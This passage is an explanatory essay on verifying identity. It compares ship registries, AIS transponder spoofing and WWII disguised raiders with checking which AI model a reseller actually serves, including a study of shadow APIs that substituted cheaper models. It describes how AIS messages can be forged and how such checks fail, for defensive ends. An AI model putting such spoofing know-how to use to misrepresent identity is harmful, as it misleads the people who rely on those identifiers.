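Cavalcanti de Mello Filho uses the term "flags of deceit", coined by Lloyd's List, for states that knowingly help such fleets operate. A ship on a fake registry has no nationality, because the state never agreed to register it, so other states can enforce their laws against it. Registration under a flag of deceit is valid, and other states generally have to respect it even though the flag state does not intend to control the ship.

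The main example is Gabon, which in 2018 authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. By 2024 the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage, because ships avoiding sanctions were joining it. The EU and the UK sanctioned the company in July 2025, but the company seemed to carry on as before.

It is difficult to prove that a state is unwilling to control its ships rather than just bad at it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites the speed at which some registers have grown as evidence of unwillingness, since a registry can hardly fail to notice a sudden influx of sanctioned tankers. Other open registries have removed sanctioned "shadow" vessels under pressure. According to CREA, Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs, and Panama removed almost two-thirds.

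The same difference would matter for AI registries. If a real authority signed its register entries, a buyer could detect a fake registry by checking the signature, but not a careless or complicit authority, whose signature would be genuine. Browser makers have this problem with the companies that issue security certificates for websites, and they stop trusting companies that issue certificates carelessly. Somebody would have to make similar decisions about AI registries.

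### What AI registers record

Existing AI registers mostly list companies and services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register them in an EU database, which *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes as mainly a contact directory. The Act classes a system as high-risk by its use, for example in education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. An entry might therefore describe software that marks exams, and the provider could later change the model inside it. Providers enter the information themselves, and no official like a ship's surveyor examines the system first.

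Most of these duties have not taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 have separate duties under the Act. They have to document how they built the model and notify the European Commission if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

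China announced its algorithm registry in 2021. It covers services that generate content or could influence public opinion, and McKernon and colleagues say its main purpose is to manage that influence. Within ten days of launching a service, the provider must file its name, the algorithm's field of use, and a self-assessment. The provider must also display its filing number on its website or app. This number is the closest AI equivalent to the number on a ship's hull and is just as easy to copy.

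New York has opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration gives the state a contact at the developer if there is an incident, but users can't use it to check which of the developer's models is running.

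### Two proposals to register models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed stricter rules in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would keep their models but have to give the government a confidential description of each one's size, training and known capabilities. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model of this kind or to use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for evidence of registration.

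McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues worked out the details a year later. A developer would have to register a model before release if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ calculations in training or a trillion weights in use at a time. Each version would have its own name and a status, such as "on the market" or "recalled". Businesses would have to check that the models they used were registered, and could do so in a public database or by looking for a digital certificate.

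The 2024 proposal also addressed when a changed model needs a new entry. Its rule was based on US drug registration, where pills with the same active ingredient can share an entry even if their doses differ. A developer could likewise group similar models into a family and describe only the most capable ones in full. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by, for example, 20 per cent in size or training. Otherwise, the developer would only have to report the new version's name.

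Neither proposal seems to have become law as proposed. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York's law is a partial successor at state level, since it registers the developers of such models. However, customers there don't have to check whether a model is in a register.

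### Matching a running system to its entry

A user who wants to know which model is running needs a way to match the system they are using to its register entry. The table shows what each register offers for doing this.

| Register | What an entry identifies | What could connect it to a running system |
|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | A provider and its system | The system's trade name |
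| China's algorithm registry | A provider and its service | A filing number displayed by the provider |
| New York's register of developers | A developer | Nothing |
| Proposal by Hadfield and colleagues | A model | Evidence of registration from the developer |
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | A model family and its versions | A version name, an identifier and a digital certificate |

None of these would have helped the researcher who paid a reseller for GPT-5 and received answers from GLM-4-9B. The researcher would look up GPT-5, find a genuine entry and feel reassured. A ban on unregistered models might not catch the reseller either, because GLM-4-9B probably wouldn't have to be registered. It is less than a hundredth of the size in McKernon and colleagues' threshold, and would probably fall below the others too.

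The digital certificate comes closest. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the certificates behind the padlock symbol in a web browser, which work because the website holds a private key that an impostor doesn't have. A similar certificate could show that a customer had reached OpenAI's own endpoint, and a reseller couldn't fake it, but it wouldn't show which model OpenAI had loaded there. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a logo that registered developers could display, which would be much weaker because anyone can copy an image.

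A register could help more if each entry included the hash of the released weights, which would provide a trusted reference to check an attestation against. The entry would also have to include the configuration for the register to cover it.

### Registering someone to hold responsible

A register can be worth having even if it fails this test. McKernon and colleagues give the example of company registration, which requires a company to name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf. Without that, an injured customer may have nobody to sue. Hadfield and colleagues expect most registrations to come from people who mean no harm, and argue that this is useful because investigators can concentrate on those who avoid registering.

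This argument seems strongest for companies that sell access to models. If universities could buy model access only from registered sellers, anonymous operators of shadow APIs would have to identify themselves or lose that business. Developers could help by publishing lists of their authorised resellers, much as governments tell the IMO who may register ships for them. A dishonest seller could still register and then substitute a different model, but customers would know where to find the seller.

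A register can also point to the wrong party. The IMO notes that fraudulent registration damages the reputation of the country whose flag a ship misuses. Similarly, if GLM-4-9B gave dangerous medical advice under the name GPT-5, the register would lead investigators to OpenAI, which would have to show that the answer came from elsewhere.

McKernon and colleagues warn that frequent or detailed reports to a model register could slow developers down and overwhelm the officials who have to read them. They therefore suggest grouping models into families and updating entries twice a year. This would reduce the reporting work but make the register less useful for identifying models. A version that DeepSeek retired in September, for example, might still appear as "on the market" months later. A register that could identify every running system would need a new entry each time a provider changed the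 precision or the safeguards.

Developers may also object that a register would expose trade secrets, and a description of how to train a powerful model could help someone build a dangerous one. Both proposals would keep sensitive details confidential, although a government database of these details would attract hackers. A register meant only to identify models could start with a name, a hash and a responsible company, which are much less sensitive because they don't reveal how the developer trained the model.

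The history of open registries suggests that developers might register wherever the rules are weakest. Hadfield and colleagues' ban on using unregistered models would limit this, because a company selling to American customers would have to register in the United States wherever it was based. McKernon and colleagues suggest that one country could recognise another's registrations, so that developers need not register separately in every country. But ship registration also works this way, and a developer could choose the most lenient country in the arrangement. The others would have to accept its entry unless they had kept the right to refuse.

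## What a broadcast or self-declared identity is worth

A register entry helps people at sea only if they can match it to the ship in front of them. Most large ships now broadcast their identity over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, a rule fully in force since the end of 2004 requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Crews must keep the transponder on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information, and a flag state can exempt certain ships.

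An AI model's identity is similarly self-declared, in the model name attached to each answer and in the model's reply when a user asks what it is. In both cases, the party whose identity is in doubt supplies the evidence.

### What a transponder sends

An AIS transponder sends short digital messages over two radio channels, and any ship or shore station in range can receive them. Every message includes the sender's Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number that works like a phone number for the ship's radio. The flag state assigns the MMSI, so it normally changes when the ship changes flag. The rest of the message depends on its type.

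| Information | Where it comes from | How often the transponder sends it |
|---|---|---|
| IMO number, name, call sign, size, type of ship | An installer enters it when fitting the equipment | Every 6 minutes |
| Position, course, speed, heading | The ship's instruments | Every 2 to 12 seconds under way, every 3 minutes at anchor |
| Draught, destination, arrival time, hazardous cargo | The crew types it in | Every 6 minutes |

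These intervals come from IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024). Fast or turning ships report most often, because their positions go out of date soonest.

The position reports contain the MMSI but not the IMO number, which stays with a ship for life. To follow a ship by its IMO number, a tracking company has to link the two numbers using a message that the same transponder sends every six minutes.

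A receiver can check whether interference has garbled an AIS message, but not who sent it, because the message has no digital signature. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, point out that any AIS set, or an ordinary software-controlled radio, can transmit under any MMSI.

Security researchers have known this for over a decade. Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit (2014) built an AIS transmitter in software and showed that their attacks affected every transponder in use, including those on lighthouses, buoys and rescue aircraft. *Cyber Pirates Ahoy! An Analysis of Cybersecurity Challenges in the Shipping Industry* (2022) lists possible attacks, including inventing navigation marks, setting off collision alarms and luring a ship with a fake rescue signal. An attacker may not need a radio. Companies that relay AIS data over the internet do little to check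 its source, so someone with access to their network could insert a ship that doesn't exist.

### Honest crews, false messages

Many false messages come from crews who aren't trying to deceive anyone. The destination field, for example, accepts any text. IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal from the EU's member states and several shipping bodies, looked at 2,115 arrivals in Rotterdam. Only 37 per cent of the ships had entered the port's standard code, and the rest used more than 30 other versions. Under the proposal, crews would choose from a list, but its timetable runs to 2030. Until then, an odd destination is very weak evidence of fraud.

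A crew can also broadcast a false position without knowing it. In GPS spoofing, somebody transmits a stronger imitation of the satellites' signals, so receivers across an area calculate the wrong position and pass it to the ships' transponders. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for such spoofing in messages from over 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025.

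They first flagged ships for which at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour window were physically implausible, meaning on land, faster than 60 knots, or more than 5 kilometres from where the ship's earlier movement predicted. They then looked for areas where several ships were flagged together, because a broken transponder or a dishonest crew normally affects only one ship. They found 31 such areas and considered the evidence of GPS spoofing strong in 22 of them. The real number is probably higher, since the method misses short episodes and small displacements.

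False position reports can have serious consequences. In January 2025, ships near Port Sudan appeared to jump onto a straight line at a particular latitude. That May, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its track had jumped to the same latitude, to five decimal places.

An AI operator can be deceived about a model's identity, just as a crew can be deceived about a ship's. The operator of a medical chatbot may buy access to a different model that a dishonest reseller calls "GPT-5", and repeat that name to patients in good faith. Checking the operator's honesty would not uncover the problem, because the false name came from the reseller.

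### Crews that falsify their own position

Raymaker and colleagues use "self-spoofing" for cases where the ship's GPS works correctly but someone on board falsifies the AIS message. They compared suspicious vessels with sanctions lists and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably doing this. The range is wide because the lower figure includes only ships with sustained anomalies, while the upper one includes any ship with an implausible report.

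The tanker *Hyperion* carried Russian oil and came under American, European and British sanctions in 2025. Its transponder reported positions on land near Vladivostok when the ship was approaching port. Other ships on the same route at the time showed nothing unusual, which suggests the false positions came from the tanker itself.

A tanker hiding its location may broadcast a false position rather than switch off its transponder, because insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign and the tanker needs both insurance and somewhere to unload. Officials in the port can see the ship, so the false position must be meant to deceive people watching from far away, such as regulators and commodity traders.

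In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the reported positions of several ships jumped at once, and found recurring patterns in the Baltic, the Black Sea and around Haifa. They warn that AIS data alone cannot show who was responsible, and that gaps in the data sometimes get through their filters and are counted as spoofing.

### What an unsigned broadcast does well

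AIS works well for avoiding collisions because the crews involved all want to avoid them. When two ships approach each other in fog, a captain who broadcasts a false position endangers his own ship. Neither captain needs proof of the other ship's name to decide which way to turn. Even so, the proposal on crew-typed fields reminds mariners not to rely too heavily on AIS for critical decisions, and the ordinary collision rules take precedence over AIS.

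Satellites and shore stations also record the broadcasts, and a crew can't take back what it transmitted last month. A crew that lies therefore has to keep its broadcasts consistent with the ship's earlier movements, its possible speed, and the reports of every ship nearby. *Hyperion*'s crew failed to match the reports of nearby ships. Similar records revealed *Xin Sheng Hai*'s change into *Talent Ace*.

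In December 2004 the IMO's safety committee condemned the online publication of AIS data, saying it could endanger ships and ports. That risk is real, but much of what outsiders know about false identities at sea comes from data that companies collected and sold anyway.

### Making the broadcast harder to fake

IMO's 2024 standards, which apply to equipment installed from January 2029, are meant to make transponders harder to misuse. Only an agent authorised by the manufacturer should be able to change the IMO number stored in a transponder. Each transponder should also broadcast its own equipment number and have that number marked on its case, so that an inspector on board can compare the two. These measures should stop a crew from typing in another ship's number, but not from using a software-controlled radio, which can send any equipment number.

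Digital signatures would let receivers authenticate radio messages too. IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other navigation aids, has described a system in which a sender broadcasts a signature immediately after each message, and receivers check it with the sender's public key. The system has worked in live trials, and an IALA group began drafting a guideline. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* adds a second method, TESLA, in which the sender attaches a short code computed with a secret key and reveals the key a little later. Receivers can then use the key to check the earlier message, but it is too late for an impostor to use it.

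Both methods are designed for VDES, a newer radio system that includes AIS and can carry more data. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025) finalised draft rules that would let ships carry VDES in place of AIS. The rules would take effect on 1 January 2028 if IMO adopted them in May 2026, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications, Search and Rescue*.

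Signatures would verify the identity of ships that use them, but they wouldn't stop impostors during the transition. Ships with old equipment will keep sending unsigned messages for years, and a ship that ignored those messages could hit the sender. As long as receivers accept unsigned messages, an impostor can leave out the signature and look like a ship that hasn't upgraded yet.

Abdul Razak and colleagues tried identifying ships by the slight distortion that imperfections in a radio's components add to everything it transmits. This method needs no cooperation from the sender, and a crew can't remove the distortion by editing the message. The team recorded ships in the Bosphorus over 13 days, trained a neural network on the first recordings, and tested it on transmissions from at least ten days later.

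One transmission is too little evidence after that long, so the method adds up evidence across many. For each transmission, it calculates *p*, the share of genuine transmissions that look even less like the enrolled radios than this one does. It then updates a running score, *g*:

new *g* = max(0, old *g* + ln(0.095 / *p*))

A typical genuine transmission, with *p* = 0.5, lowers the score by about 1.7, while a strange one, with *p* = 0.01, raises it by about 2.3. The alarm threshold was around 37, so it would take 17 such strange transmissions in a row to trigger an alarm, which a moving ship would send in a few minutes. At that threshold the system caught 88.8 per cent of unfamiliar radios and raised false alarms on 5.3 per cent of familiar ones. The threshold needed updating with recent genuine traffic, because false alarms rose to 20.9 per cent with the original one.

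The same study tested two ways to catch a known ship transmitting under another known ship's MMSI. Checking whether the radio belonged to any enrolled ship did no better than a coin toss, since the radio did belong to one. Comparing the radio with the particular ship named in the message caught almost all cases. A buyer of AI access could make the same mistake as the first check by confirming only that an answer came from some reputable developer's model, and not that it came from the model on the invoice.

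### Paint, borrowed letters and false distress calls

In 1941 a merchant ship's crew declared its identity with its paint, flag and signal letters, a four-letter code hoisted as flags. A raider's crew could imitate all of these. They repainted the hull at sea, put up dummy funnels and changed the height of the masts. German shipyards had fitted the raider *Kormoran* with hidden guns and equipment for altering its appearance.

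*Kormoran*'s voyage shows how easily its crew could change the ship's identity. According to sea.museum, they painted it to resemble the Japanese *Sakito Maru* around the end of April 1941. It patrolled off East Africa under that disguise in May, then became a different Japanese ship as it sailed towards the Bay of Bengal. In late June it attacked the Yugoslav *Velebit* and the Australian *Mareeba* on the same day. The crew then disguised it as the Dutch *Straat Malakka*, which was probably useful in case anyone had reported its old appearance. It was still posing as the *Straat Malakka* when it met the Australian cruiser *Sydney* in November.

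Borrowed signal letters worked better than invented ones. The British Admiralty's *Actions with Enemy Disguised Raiders 1940-1941* (1942) describes how the cruiser *Leander* stopped an unknown ship in the Indian Ocean in February 1941. The ship raised the British merchant flag and, after a five-minute delay, the letters GJYD. *Leander*'s crew couldn't find these in either of two signal books. The ship was the Italian raider *Ramb I*, and *Leander* sank it.

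Ten weeks later a seaplane from the cruiser *Cornwall* read the signal letters of another suspicious ship. The letters were those of the Norwegian *Tamerlane*, which the ship closely resembled. As *Cornwall* closed in, the ship began sending radio distress calls, saying that it was the *Tamerlane* and that a raider was attacking it. An honest Norwegian captain would have done the same if he had mistaken the British cruiser for a German one. *Cornwall* fired two warning shots but held back from a direct attack, and came within range of the ship's guns. The ship was the German raider *Pinguin*, which hit *Cornwall* twice before the cruiser sank it.

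Genuine distress calls were a serious danger to raiders because they gave away their positions. *Kormoran*'s crew destroyed the bridge of one Greek freighter to stop it from sending any. *Pinguin*'s captain was able to use the same signal as part of his disguise because anyone with a radio could send it.

AIS alone would not have stopped these disguises, because *Kormoran* could have transmitted the *Straat Malakka*'s number. It would have helped if the real *Straat Malakka* had been transmitting the same number from somewhere else, since the two signals would have contradicted each other. But a merchant captain in wartime would probably have switched his transponder off to hide from submarines.

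### The name a model gives

A program that queries a model specifies an address and a model name. A researcher who switches to a shadow API usually changes the address but keeps the official model name. The reseller's software can copy that name from the request into the reply, so the label "GPT-5" on an answer may show only that the customer asked for GPT-5.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. A model can name itself correctly only if its training or its system prompt supplied the name. The web contains a lot of text in which ChatGPT says it is ChatGPT, and a model trained on that text may repeat the claim. A wrong name therefore doesn't prove that a reseller has substituted another model, just as a mistyped destination in a ship's transponder broadcast doesn't prove smuggling. Getting the advertised name is even weaker evidence that the model is genuine, since a dishonest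 reseller can instruct any model to give it.

Everyone who uses a model over the internet is like the distant observers whom *Hyperion*'s crew set out to mislead. No one fills the role of the port official, who can see from the quay which ship is really there.

### What 24 endpoints supplied

The best evidence on how often these labels are false is the shadow API study by Zhang and colleagues, published in March 2026. They found the services through published research:

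1. They collected papers accepted in 2024 by two leading AI conferences, ICLR and ACL, and kept the 2,113 with public code.
2. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to a shadow API.
3. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, which led to more projects and more addresses, and repeated this until they found nothing new.

This produced the 17 services and 187 papers mentioned earlier. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. The team then chose three popular services that were open to the public and offered a wide range of models. It labelled these services A, E and H and tested the same eight models at each.

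| Service | Endpoints matching a different model | Right model, but answers unusually far from the official ones | Average accuracy lost on maths and science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 9.81 points |
| E | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2.64 points |
| H | 4 of 8 | None | 6.46 points |

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) failed identification. To test the fingerprinting tool, the team set up six endpoints, three running the claimed model and three running a substitute. The tool wrongly flagged endpoints running the claimed model 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. With a 3 per cent error rate, 24 endpoints all running the claimed model would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so tool errors are unlikely to explain 11 failures. However, the tool could be less accurate on real services than on the team's own endpoints, and the team does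 not extend its results to the other 14 services.

In one of the clearest cases, service H charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but the endpoint's answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. When the team tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 42.93 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 44.61 for the official GPT-4o-mini. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 3.33 per cent against 14.44. A customer who checked the endpoint with science questions would probably have noticed nothing, and even the gap on AIME amounts to only about three of the 30 problems.

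The GPT-5 endpoints are more puzzling. At services A and E, the fingerprinting tool matched them to GLM-4-9B, but their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The services may have used a stronger model that the tool did not recognise, or sent the maths problems to a different model from the one that answered the fingerprinting questions. The evidence seems to show more clearly that something was wrong than which model replaced GPT-5.

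Some endpoints matched the advertised model but still performed badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro at service A lost 40 points on AIME. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose medical score more than halved at all three services, also lost over 40 points on a test of legal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real Gemini 2.5 Flash but switched off or cut short its step-by-step reasoning to save money, though they can't confirm it.

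Price was not a reliable guide to a model's identity either. Service A charged the official rate for GPT-5 and about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both endpoints failed identification. Across all 24 endpoints, the team found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, although a modest one could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

Some sellers in the wider market have responded by putting "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but these badges are also self-declared. Even a genuine test shows only which model was running at the time, since a reseller can switch models the next day.

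### Making a false declaration costly

The value of a declaration depends on how much more often honest parties make it than dishonest ones do. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds after the declaration = odds before × (chance that an honest seller makes it ÷ chance that a dishonest seller makes it)

Suppose a buyer thinks that one reseller in five substitutes models, so the odds are 4 to 1 that an endpoint is genuine. Every seller, honest or not, labels its answers "GPT-5", so seeing the label leaves the odds at 4 to 1. The label doesn't constrain a seller who wants to cheat, but it does help honest parties coordinate. For example, a customer can use it to decide which instructions to follow or which version to report in a paper.

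A declared identity would be worth more if OpenAI signed each answer, because a reseller who used another model couldn't produce the signature. Sellers could also sign their own declarations. A seller's signature wouldn't prove that "this answer came from GPT-5" is true, but the seller couldn't later deny having said it. A customer whose tests pointed to another model could then show the signed declaration to a court.

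A ship's AIS broadcast reaches everyone in range, so many people can compare it with what they know, whereas an AI model's answer normally reaches only one customer. A reseller could supply the real GPT-5 to a testing company and a cheaper model to everyone else, and no public record would show the difference. Customers could create a partial record by saving and sharing their raw answers with the date and address, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish such records with their papers.

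For AI agents the roles are reversed, and the website needs to know who is visiting. Automated visitors have traditionally given their name in a text field that anyone can fill in, much like an MMSI. An agent's operator can instead sign each request. The signature identifies the operator but not the model, since the operator can change the model without changing the key. An identifier like the one Chan and colleagues proposed would add information about the particular system, but the website would still depend on the operator to attach it to the right system.

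Signed requests also have the same transition problem as signed AIS messages, because a dishonest agent can leave out the signature while websites still accept unsigned visitors. Websites can refuse unsigned visitors more freely than ships can ignore unsigned messages, since turning away a visitor doesn't risk a collision. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile where AI systems make payments or contact people. A bank could reasonably require signed requests from agents long before a news site did.

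## Challenges that only the true holder can answer

A raider's crew could copy anything visible on another ship and look up its signal letters in a book. To expose the raider, a warship's crew had to ask for something that only the real ship's officers would know.

When war broke out, captains of British Commonwealth merchant ships opened sealed envelopes, each containing a secret four-letter call sign for that ship alone. In December 1940, the British Admiralty adapted these call signs into a visual challenge and reply (Nicholson, 2000, *The HMAS Sydney*). Dutch ships joined the scheme on 1 June 1941.

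When an unknown ship gave its name, a warship's crew looked up the secret call sign for that name and signalled its two middle letters. The unknown ship's crew had to reply with the two outer letters. The *Straat Malakka*'s secret call sign was IIKP, so the challenge was IK and the correct reply was IP. A crew that had to guess had one chance in 676 (26 × 26) of being right.

The answer was the same every time, so anyone who watched one exchange learned all four letters. Merchant crews also could not check who was challenging them. According to Nicholson, raiders challenged merchant ships and noted the replies.

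### Two ships that could not reply

In February 1941, the cruiser *Leander* met the Italian raider *Ramb I*, whose false signal letters made *Leander*'s captain suspicious. At 11.41 a.m. he made the secret challenge and got no reply. Four minutes later he ordered the ship to stop so he could send a boarding party. The Italians raised their own flag at 11.50 and opened fire at 11.53.

The ships were then only 3,000 yards (2.7 kilometres) apart. The Italians shot badly, and none of their guns fired more than three rounds before the crew abandoned ship. Vice-Admiral Leatham, who commanded the East Indies station, commended *Leander* for sinking the raider. According to the Admiralty's summary, *Leander* was perhaps lucky to escape what happened to the Australian cruiser *Sydney* less than nine months later.

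*Sydney* met *Kormoran* off Western Australia at about 4 p.m. on 19 November 1941. Everything known about the signals comes from the German survivors. They said that *Kormoran*'s captain, Detmers, turned away into the sun at full speed, and that *Sydney* followed and signalled NNJ, an order to identify the ship, for half an hour without getting an answer.

From seven miles away, *Sydney*'s crew asked in plain language for the ship's signal letters. The Germans hoisted the *Straat Malakka*'s ordinary letters between the funnel and the foremast, where *Sydney*'s crew could not see them properly. The Admiralty suspected this was a trick to draw the cruiser closer. *Sydney* kept approaching while its crew repeated the request until the Germans moved the flags.

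*Sydney* then asked where the ship was bound, and the Germans answered "Batavia". *Sydney* next hoisted the flags IK, which in the international signal code meant "prepare for a cyclone, hurricane or typhoon". This made no sense to the Germans. When *Sydney* asked in plain language for the secret letters, Detmers had no answer. He dropped the screens hiding his guns and opened fire from about a mile away.

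*Kormoran*'s shells wrecked *Sydney*'s bridge, and a torpedo hit the ship near its forward guns. *Sydney* fired back and set *Kormoran* alight. Within about half an hour both ships were burning and the fight was almost over. *Sydney* steamed slowly away and sank with all 645 aboard. More than 300 of *Kormoran*'s crew survived.

On this account the challenge worked, because a ship claiming to be the *Straat Malakka* couldn't give the *Straat Malakka*'s letters. But *Sydney*'s crew learned this when they were so close that a converted merchant ship could hardly miss them. The danger of getting too close was already well known. In 1915, after a disguised German minelayer torpedoed a British ship, Admiral Jellicoe ordered captains to approach suspicious ships only from angles where those ships couldn't torpedo them.

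A challenge can also provoke an attack. In March 1942 the armed merchant cruiser *Cheshire* passed three miles from a ship that identified itself as the *Inverbank*, and let it go without making the secret challenge. The real *Inverbank* was elsewhere, and the stranger may have been a German minelayer. Vice-Admiral Tait, commander of the South Atlantic station, thought the omission may have been fortunate. *Cheshire*'s crew were not at action stations, and a raider that could not answer the challenge would have had good reason to fire first.

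### Did the Germans know the reply?

Nicholson doesn't believe the survivors. He thinks *Kormoran* gave the correct reply, IP, and that *Sydney* approached because its captain, Joseph Burnett, was satisfied that *Kormoran* was Dutch.

Some evidence suggests that the scheme had leaked. In January 1941, *Kormoran*'s boarding party captured code books from the British ship *Afric Star* before its crew could destroy them. Within three and a half hours, the Germans used them to confirm the name of their next victim. Two other raiders captured more material in April. According to Nicholson, the Admiralty concluded that the Germans probably knew the secret call signs in general, and replaced the system on 15 July 1942. The Royal Navy's official historian later recorded that the Germans had held some of them.

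According to papers that *Kormoran*'s doctor carried home in a prisoner exchange in 1943, the Germans had not understood *Sydney*'s two letters, but thought they might be the second and third letters of the *Straat Malakka*'s secret call sign. Nicholson asks how people who knew nothing of the system could have guessed this. But by then the survivors had spent more than a year in captivity, and their interrogators' questions may have given them the idea.

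None of this shows that Detmers had the letters IIKP. The raiders captured their code books before the Dutch call signs came into force, so Nicholson has to suppose that the books listed some of them in advance, or that the Germans got them another way. Nicholson also cites Admiralty drafts from 1944, which warned that a correct reply was "not certain proof of innocence". He thinks this refers to *Sydney* because he knows of no similar incident, but the warning could equally have been a precaution after the earlier leaks.

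Other historians accepted the German account. Gill, who wrote the official Australian history, thought the prisoners' ability to correctly quote the letters IK supported their story, according to *The Engagement*, by the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade. Barbara Winter, who wrote a book about the battle, told a hearing in Brisbane that Detmers could not have had the secret call sign, according to an article from the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

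The timing of the challenge matters most, because if *Sydney* hoisted IK when it was already a mile away, a correct reply can't explain why it had come so close. Nicholson therefore needs an earlier challenge from a safe distance, which the survivors did not describe. He infers one from Burnett's character, arguing that such a careful officer would have stayed at action stations and out of danger until he was satisfied. But the Canberra Times' *Sydney had good reason to close in on ship* reports that on at least three earlier occasions the ship's logs contained no record of *Sydney* going to action stations.

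That detail came out at an inquiry led by Terence Cole, which the Australian government set up after searchers found both wrecks in 2008. The inquiry examined 77 witnesses and reported in July 2009. The Western Australian Museum's *The Cole Inquiry* quotes its finding that there was "no reason to doubt the general accuracy of the German account" of the approach and the signals. Cole concluded that Burnett had wrongly judged the ship innocent, although it was not on his plot of expected shipping, and that *Sydney* never went to action stations. He also found no substance in any of the theories of German deceit and conspiracy.

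The survivors told the truth about almost everything that underwater photographs of the wrecks could check, including the short range and the torpedo hit. The wrecks can't show which flags the ships hoisted, but the survivors' accuracy elsewhere makes the German account of the signals seem much more likely than Nicholson's. The Admiralty was still right to replace the call signs, because warships had to carry the answers for every merchant ship they might meet, and one captured book could expose many of them.

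### What silence is worth

The other ship had been silent for half an hour before *Sydney*'s crew hoisted IK. Whether that should have alarmed them depends on how often ships sailing under their own names failed to answer.

On 13 March 1942 the cruiser *Durban* signalled NNJ to a ship off South Africa and got no reply, which *Durban*'s crew did not find unusual. They asked the ship's name by lamp, and it answered that it was the *Levernbank*, bound from New York. The sea was too rough for boarding, so *Durban* let it go. The Admiralty later had little doubt that the ship was the *Speybank*, a British ship that the Germans had captured and probably turned into a minelayer.

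*Durban* estimated from experience that only 25 per cent of merchant ships answered NNJ correctly. The Admiralty's account is inconsistent about whether NNJ was a request for a ship's ordinary letters or its secret ones. The estimate is still useful for working out what a warship should have concluded when a ship did not reply.

Suppose a warship meets 1,000 unidentified ships, 10 of them are raiders, and raiders never answer correctly. The table shows how the chance that a ship that fails to answer correctly is a raider changes as honest ships answer more reliably.

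| Honest ships that answer correctly | Silent honest ships | Silent raiders | Chance that a silent ship is a raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 743 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 95% | about 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 99% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

At *Durban*'s rate, silence raises the chance that a ship is an impostor from 1 per cent to only 1.3 per cent. That is too weak to justify firing on the ship, or even chasing it for an afternoon. If 95 per cent of honest ships had answered, silence would have justified keeping well away until someone ashore confirmed the ship's position.

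A correct reply is much stronger evidence than silence. If raiders can't answer, a correct reply clears a ship completely, even when most honest ships don't answer. At *Durban*'s rate, if one raider in ten has the letters, a ship that answers correctly still has a 0.4 per cent chance of being a raider.

Genuine merchant ships could fail the challenge for innocent reasons. *Signals, Submarines and Speedboats*, another chapter of the parliamentary committee's report, cites Winter's point that although *Sydney*'s crew could look up the *Straat Malakka*'s secret call sign, it may never have been issued to the ship. Burnett had complained in September 1941 that three merchant ships had failed to follow the procedure when challenged. Nicholson takes this as a sign that he was strict about it. It also means that he had recently met several ships that failed the test, none of which seems to have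 been a raider.

AI providers are now in roughly the position of merchant ships in 1942. Hardly any of them can give a customer signed evidence of which model is running, so a provider that offers none is probably ordinary. Failing to offer it would be more suspicious if large customers or a regulator required it and most providers supplied it.

### A question that never repeats

Digital signatures fix the worst faults of the secret call signs. Checking that someone holds a particular private key takes three steps:

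1. The checker picks a long random number and sends it to the holder.
2. The holder uses the private key to calculate a signature for that number.
3. The checker uses the public key to confirm that the signature fits the number.

Suppose the real *Straat Malakka* had used such a key. *Kormoran*'s wireless operators could have recorded a hundred of its replies, but each would have been the signature for an old number, and *Sydney* would have sent a new one. Posing as a warship to collect replies would have failed for the same reason, since the chance of a random 256-bit number repeating is negligible. A captured code book would not have helped either, because it would have contained only public keys.

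A signature still proves only that someone with the private key has replied. Raiders who captured a ship, as they did the *Speybank*, could answer every challenge correctly if its key was on board.

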